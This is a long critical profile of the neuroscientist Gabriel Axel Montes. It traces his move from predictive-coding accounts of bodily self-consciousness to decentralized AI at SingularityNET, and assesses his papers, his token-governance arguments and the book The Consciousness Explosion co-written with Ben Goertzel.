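# Gabriel Axel Montes: from neuroscience to SingularityNET and AI alignment

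## Training in neuroscience and the study of the self

Gabriel Axel Montes is a neuroscientist who writes about consciousness and artificial intelligence (AI). He directs a master's programme in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across most domains. According to the California Institute for Human Science's page *Gabriel Axel Montes, Ph.D*, the programme is the world's first accredited master's degree in the subject, and Montes was working on AGI with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel by 2017.

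Until then he had studied the brain, and increasingly the sense of owning a body, being located in it and acting through it, which neuroscientists call bodily self-consciousness. This subject is relevant to AI because if the self is a model that a brain builds, a machine might build one too. A person might also learn to build a different one. Montes's early papers pursue both ideas.

### Education and research posts

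Montes earned a bachelor's degree in neurobiology from the University of Florida and a master's in neuroscience and cognition from Utrecht University. The University of Newcastle's page *Mr Gabriel Axel Montes* lists visiting posts at Utrecht's brain centre from December 2009 to December 2010 and in the neurology department of the University of California, Los Angeles, from January to September 2010. Before his doctorate, he did mostly conventional laboratory neuroscience, studying the genetics of schizophrenia and using gene expression and cultured neurons to model language and autism. He also worked on the evolutionary neurobiology of viewing visual art. In 2011 he founded a venture called Neural Axis.

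Montes published his early work under the name Gabriel Axel, including a U.S. News column in 2013 and a book chapter in 2015. In the column, *Why Your Brain Loves Yoga*, Axel (2013) explained that he had gone into neuroscience looking for consciousness itself, and had come to think that it "had to be lived and directly experienced". He called yoga a "scientific technology" and cited neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to rewire itself through experience, as support. That argument applies equally well to other learned skills, such as playing the violin, but the column does explain why a laboratory scientist went on to study meditation and yoga.

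Montes's doctorate, at the University of Newcastle in Australia and the nearby Hunter Medical Research Institute, began as a clinical project. The project was about the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own movements, in stroke patients who had lost some control of an arm. Montes planned to model that feeling mathematically and then study whether mind-body practices could change it.

The plan changed in the autumn of 2015, when he spent about five weeks at the Interacting Minds Centre of Aarhus University in Denmark. Axel later wrote that he had arrived with "a bit of uncertainty over my research question" and had rediscovered the question central to his interests. He did not state the question, but he described wanting to chart the practices people have used throughout history to deliberately alter consciousness.

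Montes completed his doctorate in 2020 with a thesis titled *Unraveling the self: from bodily self-consciousness to artificial general intelligence*. Three theoretical papers from 2017 and 2018, during the doctorate, show how he moved from the first subject to the second. They build on other people's experiments.

### The self as a prediction

The papers are based on a family of theories in which the brain predicts its sensory input. In predictive coding, higher levels of the nervous system send predictions of incoming sensation to lower levels, which send back only the error, the part that the predictions missed. In this account, a person perceives the set of predictions that leaves the least error after the brain gives more weight to the signals it treats as reliable.

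The rubber-hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported in 1998, shows what this implies for the body. A participant looks at a rubber hand while their real hand is hidden behind a screen, and an experimenter strokes both hands at the same time. Many participants report that the rubber hand feels like their own, and their behaviour and bodily reactions fit the report. The match between the strokes they see and the strokes they feel could mean that the hand they see is theirs and each stroke has a single cause, or that the hand is not theirs and the match is a coincidence.

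Karl Friston's free-energy principle puts such a contest into a single quantity. Friston, a British neuroscientist, holds that living systems persist by keeping a bound on surprise low, and he calls that bound free energy:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

Here o stands for the sensations, s for their hidden causes, p(s) for the belief before the sensations arrive, and q(s) for the belief now under consideration. Complexity measures how far q(s) has moved from p(s), and accuracy measures how well q(s) accounts for the sensations. F is never less than the surprise, −ln p(o), so lowering F limits how large the surprise can be.

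In an invented example of this trade, the brain starts with a 20% belief that the rubber hand is its own. A synchronized stroke has a 90% chance of occurring if the hand is its own and a 10% chance if it is not. After one such stroke, three possible beliefs score as follows (rounded, in natural-log units).

| Belief that the hand is mine | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.00 | −1.86 | 1.86 |
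| 69% | 0.57 | −0.78 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 1.61 | −0.11 | 1.71 |

Leaving the belief at its prior value fails to explain the stroke, and raising it to certainty adds too much complexity. The minimum is at 69%, the same value Bayes' rule gives. Strokes that are out of step reverse the odds and lower the belief to about 3%. The real hand's only advantage in the calculation is a strong prior, which evidence can outweigh.

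Active inference adds that the brain can also reduce error by acting to make the world fit its prediction, rather than revising the prediction through perception. The participant can try to wiggle a finger, see that the rubber hand stays still, and so end the illusion. On this account, an ordinary reach begins as a prediction of how the arm will feel once it has moved, which the muscles then make true. After a stroke, the brain may make the prediction but the arm may fail to fulfil it. This makes active inference a natural framework for Montes to have chosen for patients whose sense of agency had suffered.

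The theory also requires a boundary between the creature and its surroundings. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* quotes a version of the argument in which a newborn has to work out what causes its sensations, and the best explanation must include a distinction between self and surroundings. The formal version of this boundary is the Markov blanket, the set of states that separates a system from its surroundings and through which the two influence each other. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside, or vice versa. An animal's blanket consists roughly of the sense organs through which the world affects it and the muscles it uses to act on the world.

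The Markov blanket and the felt body can have different boundaries. A rubber hand that feels like mine is still outside my blanket, since no nerve runs to it. People also disagree about how literally to take these ideas. *Life and Mind*, a thesis on the free-energy principle and phenomenology, defends an instrumentalist reading, on which the principle is a tool for building models of living things. If that is right, a successful free-energy model of the self does not show that the self is a computation other hardware could run. Someone who wants to get from bodily self-consciousness to AGI has to argue for that claim separately.

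### Two papers on living machines

In July 2017 a conference called Living Machines met at Stanford to discuss biomimetic systems, those that copy designs found in nature. Montes had two papers in its proceedings. The more ambitious, "Causal Biomimesis: Self-replication as Evolutionary Consequence", makes a claim about where technology is heading. Its abstract, which the University of Newcastle reproduces, yields an argument in four steps:

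1. Hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives, have made tools and experimented with them for millions of years.
2. That activity eventually produced computers and artificial agents, whose stated purposes are to explain human biology and consciousness, to automate tasks and to help treat disease.
3. Much of the expensive research into complex natural systems has brought little reward in treatments.
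4. What tool-making and the imitation of nature lead to, whatever their stated purposes, is the full-scale replication in machines of human cognition and agency, and potentially of consciousness. Montes calls this outcome "virtually inevitable".

Montes calls the mechanism behind this process auto-catalysis. In chemistry, a reaction is autocatalytic when its own product speeds it up. In his account, tools that imitate some part of human thinking help people build tools that imitate more of it, until synthetic agents reproduce without biology, which can happen without anyone intending it.

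The idea of a loop between tools and minds has decent support. *Technology led to more abstract causal reasoning* argues that tool-making and causal thinking evolved together in the human line, and some hominins came to reason about forces in a way that other primates do not. Korth (2025), in *Tool evolution as a prerequisite for consciousness*, goes further and treats tools as an evolving population in which people copy tools reliably, modify them, and keep the ones that serve human needs.

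Korth's criterion, however, is a problem for Montes's conclusion. If tools survive by serving human needs, selection favours whatever is useful, and a useful machine need not resemble its maker, just as an aircraft need not flap its wings to fly. Such selection will replicate human cognition only where that is the best way to get the work done, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to add agency or consciousness unless they arise along with the rest. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument, and the third premise does not strengthen it. If decades of costly research have failed to master complex natural systems, that is some evidence that such systems are hard to copy.

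The historical record is thin as well. The oldest stone tools that Montes cites are 3.3 million years old. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* points out that researchers rely on indirect evidence such as artefacts, because speech and behaviour leave few traces in bone. Many of them place the turning point, when sophisticated objects become more common, between about 70,000 and 50,000 years ago. An autocatalytic process can run slowly for a long time before it accelerates, so the delay of some three million years does not refute Montes. But the delay fits equally well with the possibility that tool-making alone was not enough and something else had to happen first. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with only one species to study.

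The scope of the claim also depends on what counts as replication. Progress in AI since 2017 has made replicating cognitive *functions* look far more likely than it did then, but similar output can come from dissimilar processes. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (2025) compares organisms with machine-learning systems and finds that causal reasoning arises and operates differently in the two, despite superficial similarities in what they do. Montes could fairly reply that a system trained on human writing still imitates human minds, but this broadens "biomimesis" so much that almost any successful AI would confirm the hypothesis. And since Montes sets no date, no delay could count against it. The argument supports a serious but conditional claim, not inevitability: if people keep making tools, and neither catastrophe nor a collective decision stops them, they will probably build machines that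 do most of what human minds do.

Montes's other paper in the volume, "Non-ordinary Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence", opens with nearly the opposite position. He writes that humans are active agents in the design of AI and that their input is critical. The two positions are compatible if such machines are certain to arrive but their character is still undecided. The second paper is about what they should be like.

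Montes argues that human consciousness has capacities outside everyday waking experience, which he calls non-ordinary consciousness. In his view, people have developed methods for cultivating these capacities since prehistoric times, including meditation and yoga, and studying those methods reveals what the capacities are. He argues that an AI whose designers ignored them would capture a narrower part of what nervous systems can do, so designers should include them. He expects this to help people understand themselves better and to help humans and machines benefit each other more.

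To make the capacities easier to work with, Montes proposes a "neurophenomenological praxis". Neurophenomenology, which the biologist Francisco Varela began, pairs trained first-person description of experience with brain measurements. Montes breaks contemplative practice into six components: attention, intention, expansion or evocation, refinement, engagement and evaluation. Other models of meditation use broader categories such as attention, self-regulation and self-awareness. He prefers the finer division because it is closer to what practitioners describe, and he wants a model he can use to train people in a practice as well as measure it.

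One difficulty is that neither Montes nor other researchers had defined the target well. *A neurophenomenological approach to non-ordinary states of consciousness* (2023), a review covering hypnosis, meditation and psychedelics, found no contemporary framework that united the field and proposed one of the same general kind as his. *A Consensus Taxonomy of Altered Nonordinary States of Consciousness* (2025) still reported vague definitions and a lack of testable criteria. An engineer trying to follow Montes's advice in 2017 would have had no agreed list of capacities to build.

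The larger problem is that a wider range of capacities is not necessarily a better one. Even if deep meditation reveals something nervous systems can do, a machine with the same capacity would not necessarily be more useful or kinder. In people, the benefits of meditation may depend on having a body under stress and a self to worry about. An AI may have neither, and then the practice would have nothing to relieve. Montes needs an argument that the function carries over to a system without the problem it evolved or developed to solve, and the abstract does not include one.

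Other researchers have since worked on related ideas. *The age of spiritual machines* (2024) describes inducing "synthetic altered states" in AI by quieting language, while *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on sources from the neuroscience of mindfulness to the Buddha's discourse on not-self. Pairing contemplative practice with AI therefore looks less eccentric than it may have in 2017, though these two papers show only that others are interested in the idea, not that it works.

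### Virtual reality and the movable self

In the third paper, *Virtual Reality for Non-Ordinary Consciousness*, Montes (2018) begins by criticizing how researchers describe experiments like the rubber-hand illusion. They treat the result as a trick that the brain plays on a person whose real place is in the physical body. Montes thinks the evidence suggests instead that people feel located in their bodies because their streams of sensation normally meet there, which over a lifetime gives the brain a very strong prior. He uses the term "self-localization fallacy" for the inference that the body is inherently the self's fixed home.

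He keeps the assumption that the brain produces consciousness and stays neutral on whether the self has any fixed location. This restraint is wise, because the experiments concern where people *feel* they are. *Why Is Virtual Reality Interesting for Philosophers?* makes the same point more exactly with the "unit of identification", the part of a conscious system's model of reality that the system identifies with. In these terms, the experiments show that the unit can change, but they leave open whether there is a self over and above the model. A person who feels located in a virtual body across the room still depends on the brain in their physical body.

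Montes writes that the brain resolves the conflict in the rubber-hand illusion by giving more weight to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, than to sight. The standard explanation is the reverse, that vision dominates touch. Suppose the rubber hand is 15 centimetres from the real one and the brain takes a weighted average of the two positions. If vision has four times the weight, the hand seems to lie 12 centimetres towards the rubber one. If the weights are swapped, it seems to move only 3 centimetres, which would make the illusion weak. Even if this is a mistake, it does not undermine the proposal, which requires only that the weights can change.

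Montes proposes using virtual reality to change a user's body schema deliberately. The user would inhabit virtual bodies that differ in size, shape, consistency or number, starting close to the familiar body and moving further away, so that the prior on the physical body gradually loosens. The user would then integrate the new body schemas with the ordinary one to keep a healthy relationship with the physical world. AI would adjust the programme to each user's strengths and weaknesses. Montes hopes this would give beginners some of the experiences that contemplative traditions reach through long practice. He also sees uses in treating neurological patients whose sense of where they are is impaired, a return to the clinical interest of his original doctorate.

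His evidence that loosening the prior would do people good is that many practitioners of meditation and yoga report identifying less with their bodies and feeling better. But those people chose the practice and kept it up, and it also brings other things, such as teachers, company and regular quiet. The reduced identification may be a by-product rather than the cause of the improvement. Montes notes that distortions of self-location are symptoms in some neurological and psychiatric patients, for whom the goal is a *more* physically bound self. He does not explain in the paper why a change that is a symptom of illness in some people is evidently an achievement in others. One plausible difference is whether the person can control entering and leaving the state.

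He also warns that children who grow up with a great deal of virtual reality may more readily feel that virtual bodies are their own, and that therapies to restore an ordinary sense of the body could become an industry. He recommends using the technology as a "primer" for practices that people then continue without it, and concedes that it "remains to be seen" whether any of this would reduce suffering. A trial could begin to answer that by training one group in altered virtual bodies for several weeks and another in ordinary virtual bodies for the same number of hours, and measuring well-being and susceptibility to the rubber-hand illusion before and after. The paper, an opinion article, only suggests that such research is worth doing.

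## Decentralized AI and the work with Ben Goertzel at SingularityNET

In his 2017 papers, Montes held that machines with human abilities were virtually inevitable and that people could still influence their character, but he did not say which people. That year he was also working with Ben Goertzel, who thought everyone should have that influence and was setting up a market for AI services that no single company or government would own.

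Goertzel trained as a mathematician and helped popularize the term "AGI". His May 2021 CV lists him as CEO and chief scientist of SingularityNET from 2017. He created it with David Hanson, whose robotics company makes the humanoid robot Sophia. Developers offer AI services on SingularityNET's marketplace, and customers pay in its own cryptocurrency tokens.

### Montes's role

According to the California Institute for Human Science, Montes "led systems that translate cognitive frameworks into deployable AI products" at companies including SingularityNET. The institute gives no job title or dates, and "led systems" could mean managing a team or designing software. His University of Newcastle profile lists no post at SingularityNET, but its latest listed post dates from 2015, so the omission means little. Mondo.NYC's speaker page, *Gabriel Axel Montes*, dates his work in emerging technologies,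 including AI and blockchain, from 2017, which fits the institute's account. None of these sources covers how he and Goertzel met.

Montes and Goertzel's joint writing began with a 2019 journal article that makes the case for SingularityNET. Their 2020 chapter on collective minds, *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*, again recommends running AI on blockchains. They later wrote a book together, *The Consciousness Explosion*.

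### The argument for an open market

The five-page 2019 article is by far the most cited work on Montes's university profile, with 89 citations in Web of Science. One of its two authors ran SingularityNET, the company used as its case study, and the abstract calls SingularityNET "a watershed project", so the article is best read as advocacy by people who knew the project well.

In *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence* (2019), Montes and Goertzel make four complaints about the AI industry. A few very large companies dominate it and serve their own stakeholders. Many businesses now need AI but lack the capital to develop it. Independent developers lack visibility and revenue. AI systems also lack common standards, so one developer's program cannot easily work with another's. Montes and Goertzel propose an open market for AI services, which they expect to make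 AI development fairer. They also expect AIs that can coordinate through this market to evolve into AGI that is "highly capable and beneficial".

The three adjectives in the title are easy to confuse. A system is distributed if its work runs on many machines, and decentralized if no single party controls it. A large search engine runs on many thousands of machines but is controlled by one company, so it is distributed and centralized. If five firms share one computer and each has an equal vote, the system is decentralized but not distributed.

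"Democratized" is the loosest of the three. *Democratising AI* points out that companies such as Microsoft and Stability AI use the word to mean that many people can use the technology. By that standard, a free chatbot is democratized even if its users have no say in how it works. Goertzel, however, told VentureBeat that the ultimate goal is "democratically created and guided AGI", which requires votes or something like them as well as access.

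The proposed market would run on a distributed ledger, a record copied across many computers that update it by a shared rule, so that no single computer can alter it undetected. A blockchain is the best-known kind. Some ledgers also run smart contracts, small programs that move money when set conditions are met.

The complaint that large firms dominate AI is still valid. Goertzel told VentureBeat that there was "a complete oligopoly of data and AI processing power", and Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, a critical review of ten such projects, finds that decentralized networks still cannot match the large firms' computing resources. But Goertzel attributes the oligopoly to the natural dynamics of capitalist economies. If he is right, and size itself brings better data and cheaper computing, a market of many small sellers would not remove the cause.

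The complaint about capital gives Montes and Goertzel's case less support than it needs. A business that cannot afford to develop AI can still rent it, just as a bakery can buy electricity without owning a power station. As Mafrur notes, the large cloud companies offer free tiers, and developers frequently publish leading models for anyone to use. Blockchain-based services may cost considerably more because running the network adds overheads. Dependence is a better complaint, since a company that rents out AI can raise the price or withdraw a model that a customer's business relies on. An open market with many sellers would reduce that dependence, provided their services were good enough to switch to.

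Independent developers did have a problem, but it was less about visibility than revenue. Sites such as Hugging Face already let anyone publish a model where others will find it. Revenue is harder to get, and a marketplace has trouble getting started because developers will not join without customers, who will not join until there is something worth buying.

Goertzel was right that AI programs needed shared standards, but his method for setting them was unnecessary. He wanted the developers on the network to vote on how, say, language programs and vision programs should exchange data, because he did not want SingularityNET to be "the expert committee". Large companies have since published standards of this kind that do not require a ledger. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, in 2024, and Google published Agent2Agent, which lets AI agents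 communicate, in 2025.

### One job, from request to rating

SingularityNET calls the programs on its network agents. According to NuNet, a company that began as a SingularityNET project, a developer creates an agent with a software kit, puts it online and waits for customers to hire it. Suppose a customer wants a one-page English summary of a two-hour interview in Portuguese. The prices in this example are invented.

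The customer searches the registry, a list of services on the ledger, and finds a summarizing agent that charges 10 tokens. The customer puts the tokens into escrow, a smart contract that holds money until the release terms are met. The summarizing agent can't transcribe speech or read Portuguese, so it uses the same registry to hire a transcription agent for 4 tokens and a translation agent for 3. It writes the summary from what they send back and keeps the remaining 3 tokens. The customer then rates the result, and the rating affects who hires the agent next.

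Writing every small payment to a ledger would be slow and expensive, so SingularityNET uses payment channels. The customer signs a running total, first for 10 tokens, then for 20 after a second job. After fifty jobs, the agent's owner submits only the last signed total, for 500 tokens, and the ledger records one payment instead of fifty. SingularityNET has published the registry, escrow and token contracts it uses for this system, along with their Ethereum addresses.

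The AI itself runs elsewhere, on servers the developers choose. Mafrur treats this as the central weakness of nearly all such projects, and the translation example shows why. If the translation agent's owner secretly uses a cheaper model than the one advertised, the ledger will still show a correct payment of 3 tokens. It holds no evidence about the quality of the translation, and the customer may not know enough Portuguese to check it.

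One partial remedy is for the summarizing agent to hire three translators and pay only if they agree, but that raises the translation bill from 3 tokens to 9, and two good translations rarely match word for word. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's contents. In 2025 this was practical only for lightweight models. Even a perfect proof would show only which model did the work, not whether it translated well. For most jobs the customer has to rely on reputation, which can be faked just as it can on any shopping site.

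The ledger lets two strangers trade without trusting a company to hold the money, but they still have to trust each other about the work. It therefore solves a narrower problem than the paper's argument requires.

### Tokens, votes and control

Whether a ledger disperses control depends on who holds the tokens. Goertzel readily acknowledged this to VentureBeat, saying that Bitcoin and Ethereum "are oligopolies too", with a few large holders who control those markets. He said that he and his colleagues had designed SingularityNET's economic logic to keep a small number of parties from taking it over.

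The voting rules give reason to doubt this. SingularityNET's 2019 roadmap gave each token one vote and, by the fifth year, let holders decide major changes by a 65% majority. If the owners of a fifth of all tokens took part, holders of 13% of all tokens could pass a proposal, and holders of just over 7% could block one. A few large holders could reach either figure, and low turnout makes it easier.

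In SingularityNET's 2024 *Decentralization Blueprint*, an elected council examined how the system worked in practice. The *Blueprint* describes the SingularityNET Foundation, which runs the project, as a hierarchical organization much like other centralized ones, but with token holders. Only the Foundation could call a vote, and it set the voting criteria. In 2024 it privately negotiated a merger of SingularityNET's token with those of two other projects, announced the deal and then held the vote. The combined body's constitution was due to be published only after the result. Fewer than 100 people had voted in the election for the council.

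The council had publicly opposed the Foundation over the merger, so it was not neutral. But one of the blueprint's four main authors worked for the Foundation, and most of the complaints are about procedure, which both sides were in a position to know about.

Different voting rules could help. Under quadratic voting, a holder's weight is the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes, while a hundred people with 100 tokens each have 1,000 votes together. The large holder can also get 1,000 votes by dividing the tokens among a hundred wallets, so the scheme works only if the network can verify that each voter is a separate person. That usually requires an authority, or at least a shared test, for deciding who is a person.

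Votes are also only one kind of control. If most agents on the network ran on computers rented from the same three companies, those companies could shut the agents down even if the tokens were widely spread.

More fundamentally, Goertzel replies that the alternatives are worse. He told VentureBeat that he could see only two possibilities, development by massive corporations in league with governments or development by a broad sample of humanity. He dismissed the idea of gathering a hundred noble geniuses to build a benevolent machine in secret and said, "We're better off with humanity, warts and all." He leaves out that governments can regulate companies or break them up, and that public laboratories can build AI too. Still, he has a point against anyone who rejects decentralization because it is imperfect. A network with thirty large token holders offers more chances to object than a company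 with one board, but only if those holders can start a vote.

### Whether access makes AGI beneficial

Montes and Goertzel argue that a fairer market would lead to a beneficial AGI, and this step in their argument needs the most support. Goertzel told VentureBeat that he could see AGI doing good only if everyone took part in making sure of it. In a later article, *The crusade against the oligopolies*, he describes the danger as advanced AGI under the control of a few parties with "selfish and narrow-minded goals and values".

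Dispersing control is a sensible protection against that danger. A would-be tyrant needs about fifty allies to misuse a network that a hundred parties govern by majority. But some harms require only one careless or malicious person. Suppose each of a hundred independent developers has a 1% chance in a given year of releasing something dangerous. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With one equally careful developer, it is 1%. The comparison is crude, because a single dominant developer might cause much greater harm and face less scrutiny. But it shows that dispersing control can make one kind of disaster less likely and another more likely. Which effect matters more depends on whether the worst harms AGI could cause require many people to cooperate or only one person with access. The abstract of the 2019 paper does not address this question.

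A marketplace adds its own difficulties. Customers provide the ratings, so a fraudster who buys a convincing fake bank letter will rate the service highly, while the person it deceives has no vote. Subcontracting can also hide the purpose of a job, because an agent that translates one paragraph of the letter or copies one logo can't detect the fraud from that task alone. Mafrur notes that decentralized platforms may have few means of filtering malicious models. In his 2026 work, Montes returned to the general problem of how people can oversee what many AI components do together.

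SingularityNET did mean to address this. In its second white paper, SingularityNET (2019) promised technology that would be "benevolent by human standards" and a network that would "incentivize and reward beneficial players". Five years later, the council reported in SingularityNET's blueprint that the organization was spending more and more on development and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety", and that no ethics or safety oversight covered the Foundation's decisions on AGI. It also complained that no one was asking what "beneficial" meant, or for whom. The council still believed that decentralized governance was essential to beneficial AGI, but it did not believe that open code and a blockchain could substitute for including the people AGI would affect. This position is more defensible than the 2019 paper's because the council saw benefit as something people have to work out together,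 not as a result of how a market is structured.

The claim that coordination will produce AGI also has a gap, though the idea of agents that hire other agents has aged well. Bitcoin Magazine describes the hope that AI programs in an open market will cooperate and form "new patterns of emergent intelligence". Human markets do something like this, since no one person knows how to make everything that goes into a car. But a market divides up tasks that somebody already knows how to describe. In the interview's example, the summarizing agent had to know that it needed a transcript and then a translation. An agent that could make such plans for any task would already have much of what people mean by general intelligence before the market supplied other agents to do the work.

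### What SingularityNET had built by 2026

The Innovator (2017) reported in October that SingularityNET expected to launch a preliminary network in November and open it to customers by mid-2018. The company built its registry, escrow and payment channels on Ethereum and later expanded to a second blockchain, Cardano. Mafrur describes adoption as gradual but growing, with uses in medical research, translation, robotics and finance.

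The marketplace, the 2019 paper's actual proposal, has done worse. The council's technical assessment in 2024 found almost no support for it in SingularityNET's own community. Developers, who according to the paper lacked visibility and revenue, found it hard to use. Many who received grants from Deep Funding, a programme SingularityNET launched in 2022, used none of SingularityNET's tools, and they usually took their finished projects elsewhere. A year later Mafrur found that transaction volumes on SingularityNET and a similar project were still modest and that many of the services differed little from those available elsewhere.

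Deep Funding is better evidence for the democratic part of the programme. Token holders vote on which proposals receive money, and volunteers do much of the work of running it. But the Foundation set the budget, and the council noticed that capable volunteers tended to become Foundation employees, because a salary is more secure than a series of grants.

Tokens let SingularityNET pay for all this without a conventional investor, but they tied its finances to speculation. Until 2023, its chief executive and finance chief set the budget by looking at the token price and the market. Mafrur cites research that found some AI-themed tokens rose by more than 41% within two weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Buyers were evidently betting on the AI theme, because ChatGPT was a centralized product from one of the companies that decentralized AI was supposed to challenge, and its release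 didn't make the tokens more useful.

The 2024 merger combined SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which CUDOS, a smaller computing network, also joined. Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025. The alliance has since moved beyond the marketplace and now sells computing power from CUDOS together with SingularityNET's software, according to The Defiant's *ASI:Cloud exits beta and starts delivering enterprise-grade AI workloads*. This partly addresses the concern about rented servers. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's promotional blog, says that the alliance's main AI model, Fetch.ai's ASI:One, is proprietary. The alliance's ownership can still be decentralized, but users of that model depend on its owner much as they would elsewhere.

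In November 2025 the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance released the first alpha version of Hyperon, Goertzel's successor to the OpenCog system he launched in 2008, and a developers' test version of its blockchain, ASI:Chain. Hyperon combines neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary learning around a shared store of knowledge. The alliance described it as fast on sparse, pattern-heavy tasks and said support for denser workloads was still to come. IT Brief UK reported that the chain's controls would record who made each change, when and why, which would make the system easier to audit than the 2019 design, if developers use it.

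Hyperon also departs from the paper's last and largest claim, in which Montes and Goertzel expected AGI to evolve as many independent AIs coordinated through a market. Eight years after SingularityNET began, its main attempt at AGI was Hyperon, a framework that Goertzel had designed and a foundation he led had paid for. The council called this the "charismatic leader model", in which a community of supporters funds one person's vision.

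## The book on consciousness, companies, talks and current posts

Goertzel designed SingularityNET so that AI programs could combine into something more intelligent than any one of them. He and Montes also asked what would happen if people joined the combination, and argued that human minds will change as AI advances and that people should prepare. Montes has pursued this idea in a book chapter, a long popular book, a start-up that planned to identify people by their brainwaves, and the degree he now directs.

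### A mind made of minds

In their 2020 chapter, Montes and Goertzel describe a mindplex, Goertzel's term for a mind made up of other minds that keep some individuality. The members can be humans, AIs or both. Each member has its own "theatre of consciousness", and so does the whole. This metaphor, which the psychologist Bernard Baars popularized, compares whatever a mind is aware of at a given moment to what a spotlight shows on a stage. Most of the mind's activity goes on outside the spotlight.

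Suppose four people search a mountain for a lost climber. As a team, they share what they see by radio and may find the climber sooner than any of them would alone, but only the four individuals are aware of anything. The reverse is true of a searcher's brain, because the searcher is aware of the mountain but the separate neurons presumably aren't. If the four formed a mindplex, each would still see their own slope, and a fifth mind would be aware of the whole mountain.

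Montes and Goertzel expect some kind of "global brain" to emerge from people and AI, and they think it could be a mindplex. They draw on the view that minds work by representing the world and on the enactive view, in which a mind exists through a creature's interaction with its surroundings. They also draw on reports of non-ordinary states of consciousness, such as deep meditation. They propose that such states reveal the inherent nature of consciousness and reality, and that a global brain's theatres would correspond to it. They therefore argue that engineers should build these features into a mindplex's design and work on its ethics and values at the same time.

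The appeal to meditation goes too far. A meditator's report that the boundary between self and world has dissolved is good evidence that experience can take that form. It is much weaker evidence that the boundary is unreal, and almost no evidence of what a network of computers would experience. Montes was more careful about this in his 2018 paper on virtual reality.

It is also unclear whether a mind can be made of minds. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, rules this out because it holds that when two systems overlap, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. If the searchers' network became more integrated than their brains, the searchers would stop being conscious. Baars's own theory, the global workspace, has no such rule, so it doesn't imply that people would lose consciousness by joining a mindplex. It ties consciousness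 to broadcasting information widely among a system's parts, and a group might do this too.

Gouveia (2020) reports a contrasting view in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the volume that contains the chapter. Another contributor, the philosopher David Pearce, considers fusion, replacement and co-evolution as possible futures for humans and intelligent machines, and argues that only co-evolution is plausible. A mindplex is at least a partial fusion. If Pearce is right, Montes and Goertzel can still hope for humans and AIs that work together very well, but as a team rather than a mindplex.

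### *The Consciousness Explosion*

The chapter is about building a collective mind, while *The Consciousness Explosion* (Goertzel and Montes, 2024) covers how individuals should live through the changes. The book is subtitled *A Mindful Human's Guide to the Coming Technological and Experiential Singularity* and runs to 784 pages in hardcover. The e-book edition credits the foreword to the robot Sophia. Goertzel chairs the futurist nonprofit Humanity+, and Humanity+ Press published the book, so it did not need an outside publisher.

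Goertzel and Montes use "technological Singularity" to mean a point at which superintelligent machines improve so much and so fast that "traditional humans" can no longer work at the forefront. They think people may still flourish if all goes well. But they hold that this Singularity will also be experiential, and that people will have to raise their level of compassion, ethics and consciousness rapidly to prosper.

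Goertzel and Montes share credit for the whole book. Their earlier work suggests which ideas each may have brought to it, but not who wrote which pages. Goertzel had been predicting human-level AI and direct links between brains and computers since the early 2000s, while Montes had argued in 2017 that contemplative practice should inform the design of AI. Goertzel has been the more visible spokesman and discussed the book in Skeptic's *The Road to Singularity*.

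The part of their forecast about machines has held up well. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, an agent has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there."

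However, fast progress in machines does not by itself speed up the human brain. An adult who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day. If AI systems produce ten times as much worthwhile text next year, that adult may have better things to read but will still get through only 120,000 words a day. People who use Astra have roughly the same memory, attention and need for sleep as they had before its release.

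Goertzel and Montes could reply, perhaps rightly, that the Singularity has not happened yet and that superintelligent machines would invent ways to alter the brain directly. But someone would still have to test those inventions on people, and greater intelligence would not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. Human experience could therefore change a great deal and still lag far behind the machines.

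In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) makes a related objection to Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the Singularity, arguing that technology alone cannot solve humanity's most pressing problems. Goertzel and Montes are less exposed to this criticism because they ask for inner change as well. But they say that people need to become more compassionate without showing that people will, and this change is usually slow. According to the California Institute for Human Science, Montes has more than 10,000 hours of contemplative practice, which would take about 27 years at an hour a day. If the Singularity is close, most readers do not have time to follow his example.

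A more modest version of the argument is still reasonable. AI will change people's work, where they get advice and perhaps who they talk to, all of which affect what a day feels like. People have good reason to prepare for these changes even if the basic workings of consciousness stay the same.

### Brain-computer interfaces and Neuralprint

The stronger version needs a faster route into the brain, such as a brain-computer interface. These devices record brain activity and turn it into commands, and some also stimulate the brain. In the abstract of a talk for DeepFest, an AI conference in Saudi Arabia, Montes predicts that breakthroughs in brain-computer interfaces will open up "barely imaginable experiences and capabilities". He says people will need "inner and outer engineering" and "a new collective operating system" to cope.

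Much of the progress so far has been in reading from the brain. Paralysed people have used implants to move cursors and produce speech. Creating new kinds of experience would require writing to the brain with similar precision, and engineers would have to know which pattern of activity produces which experience. Cochlear implants send signals into the nervous system, but they provide only a rough version of a sense that most people already have.

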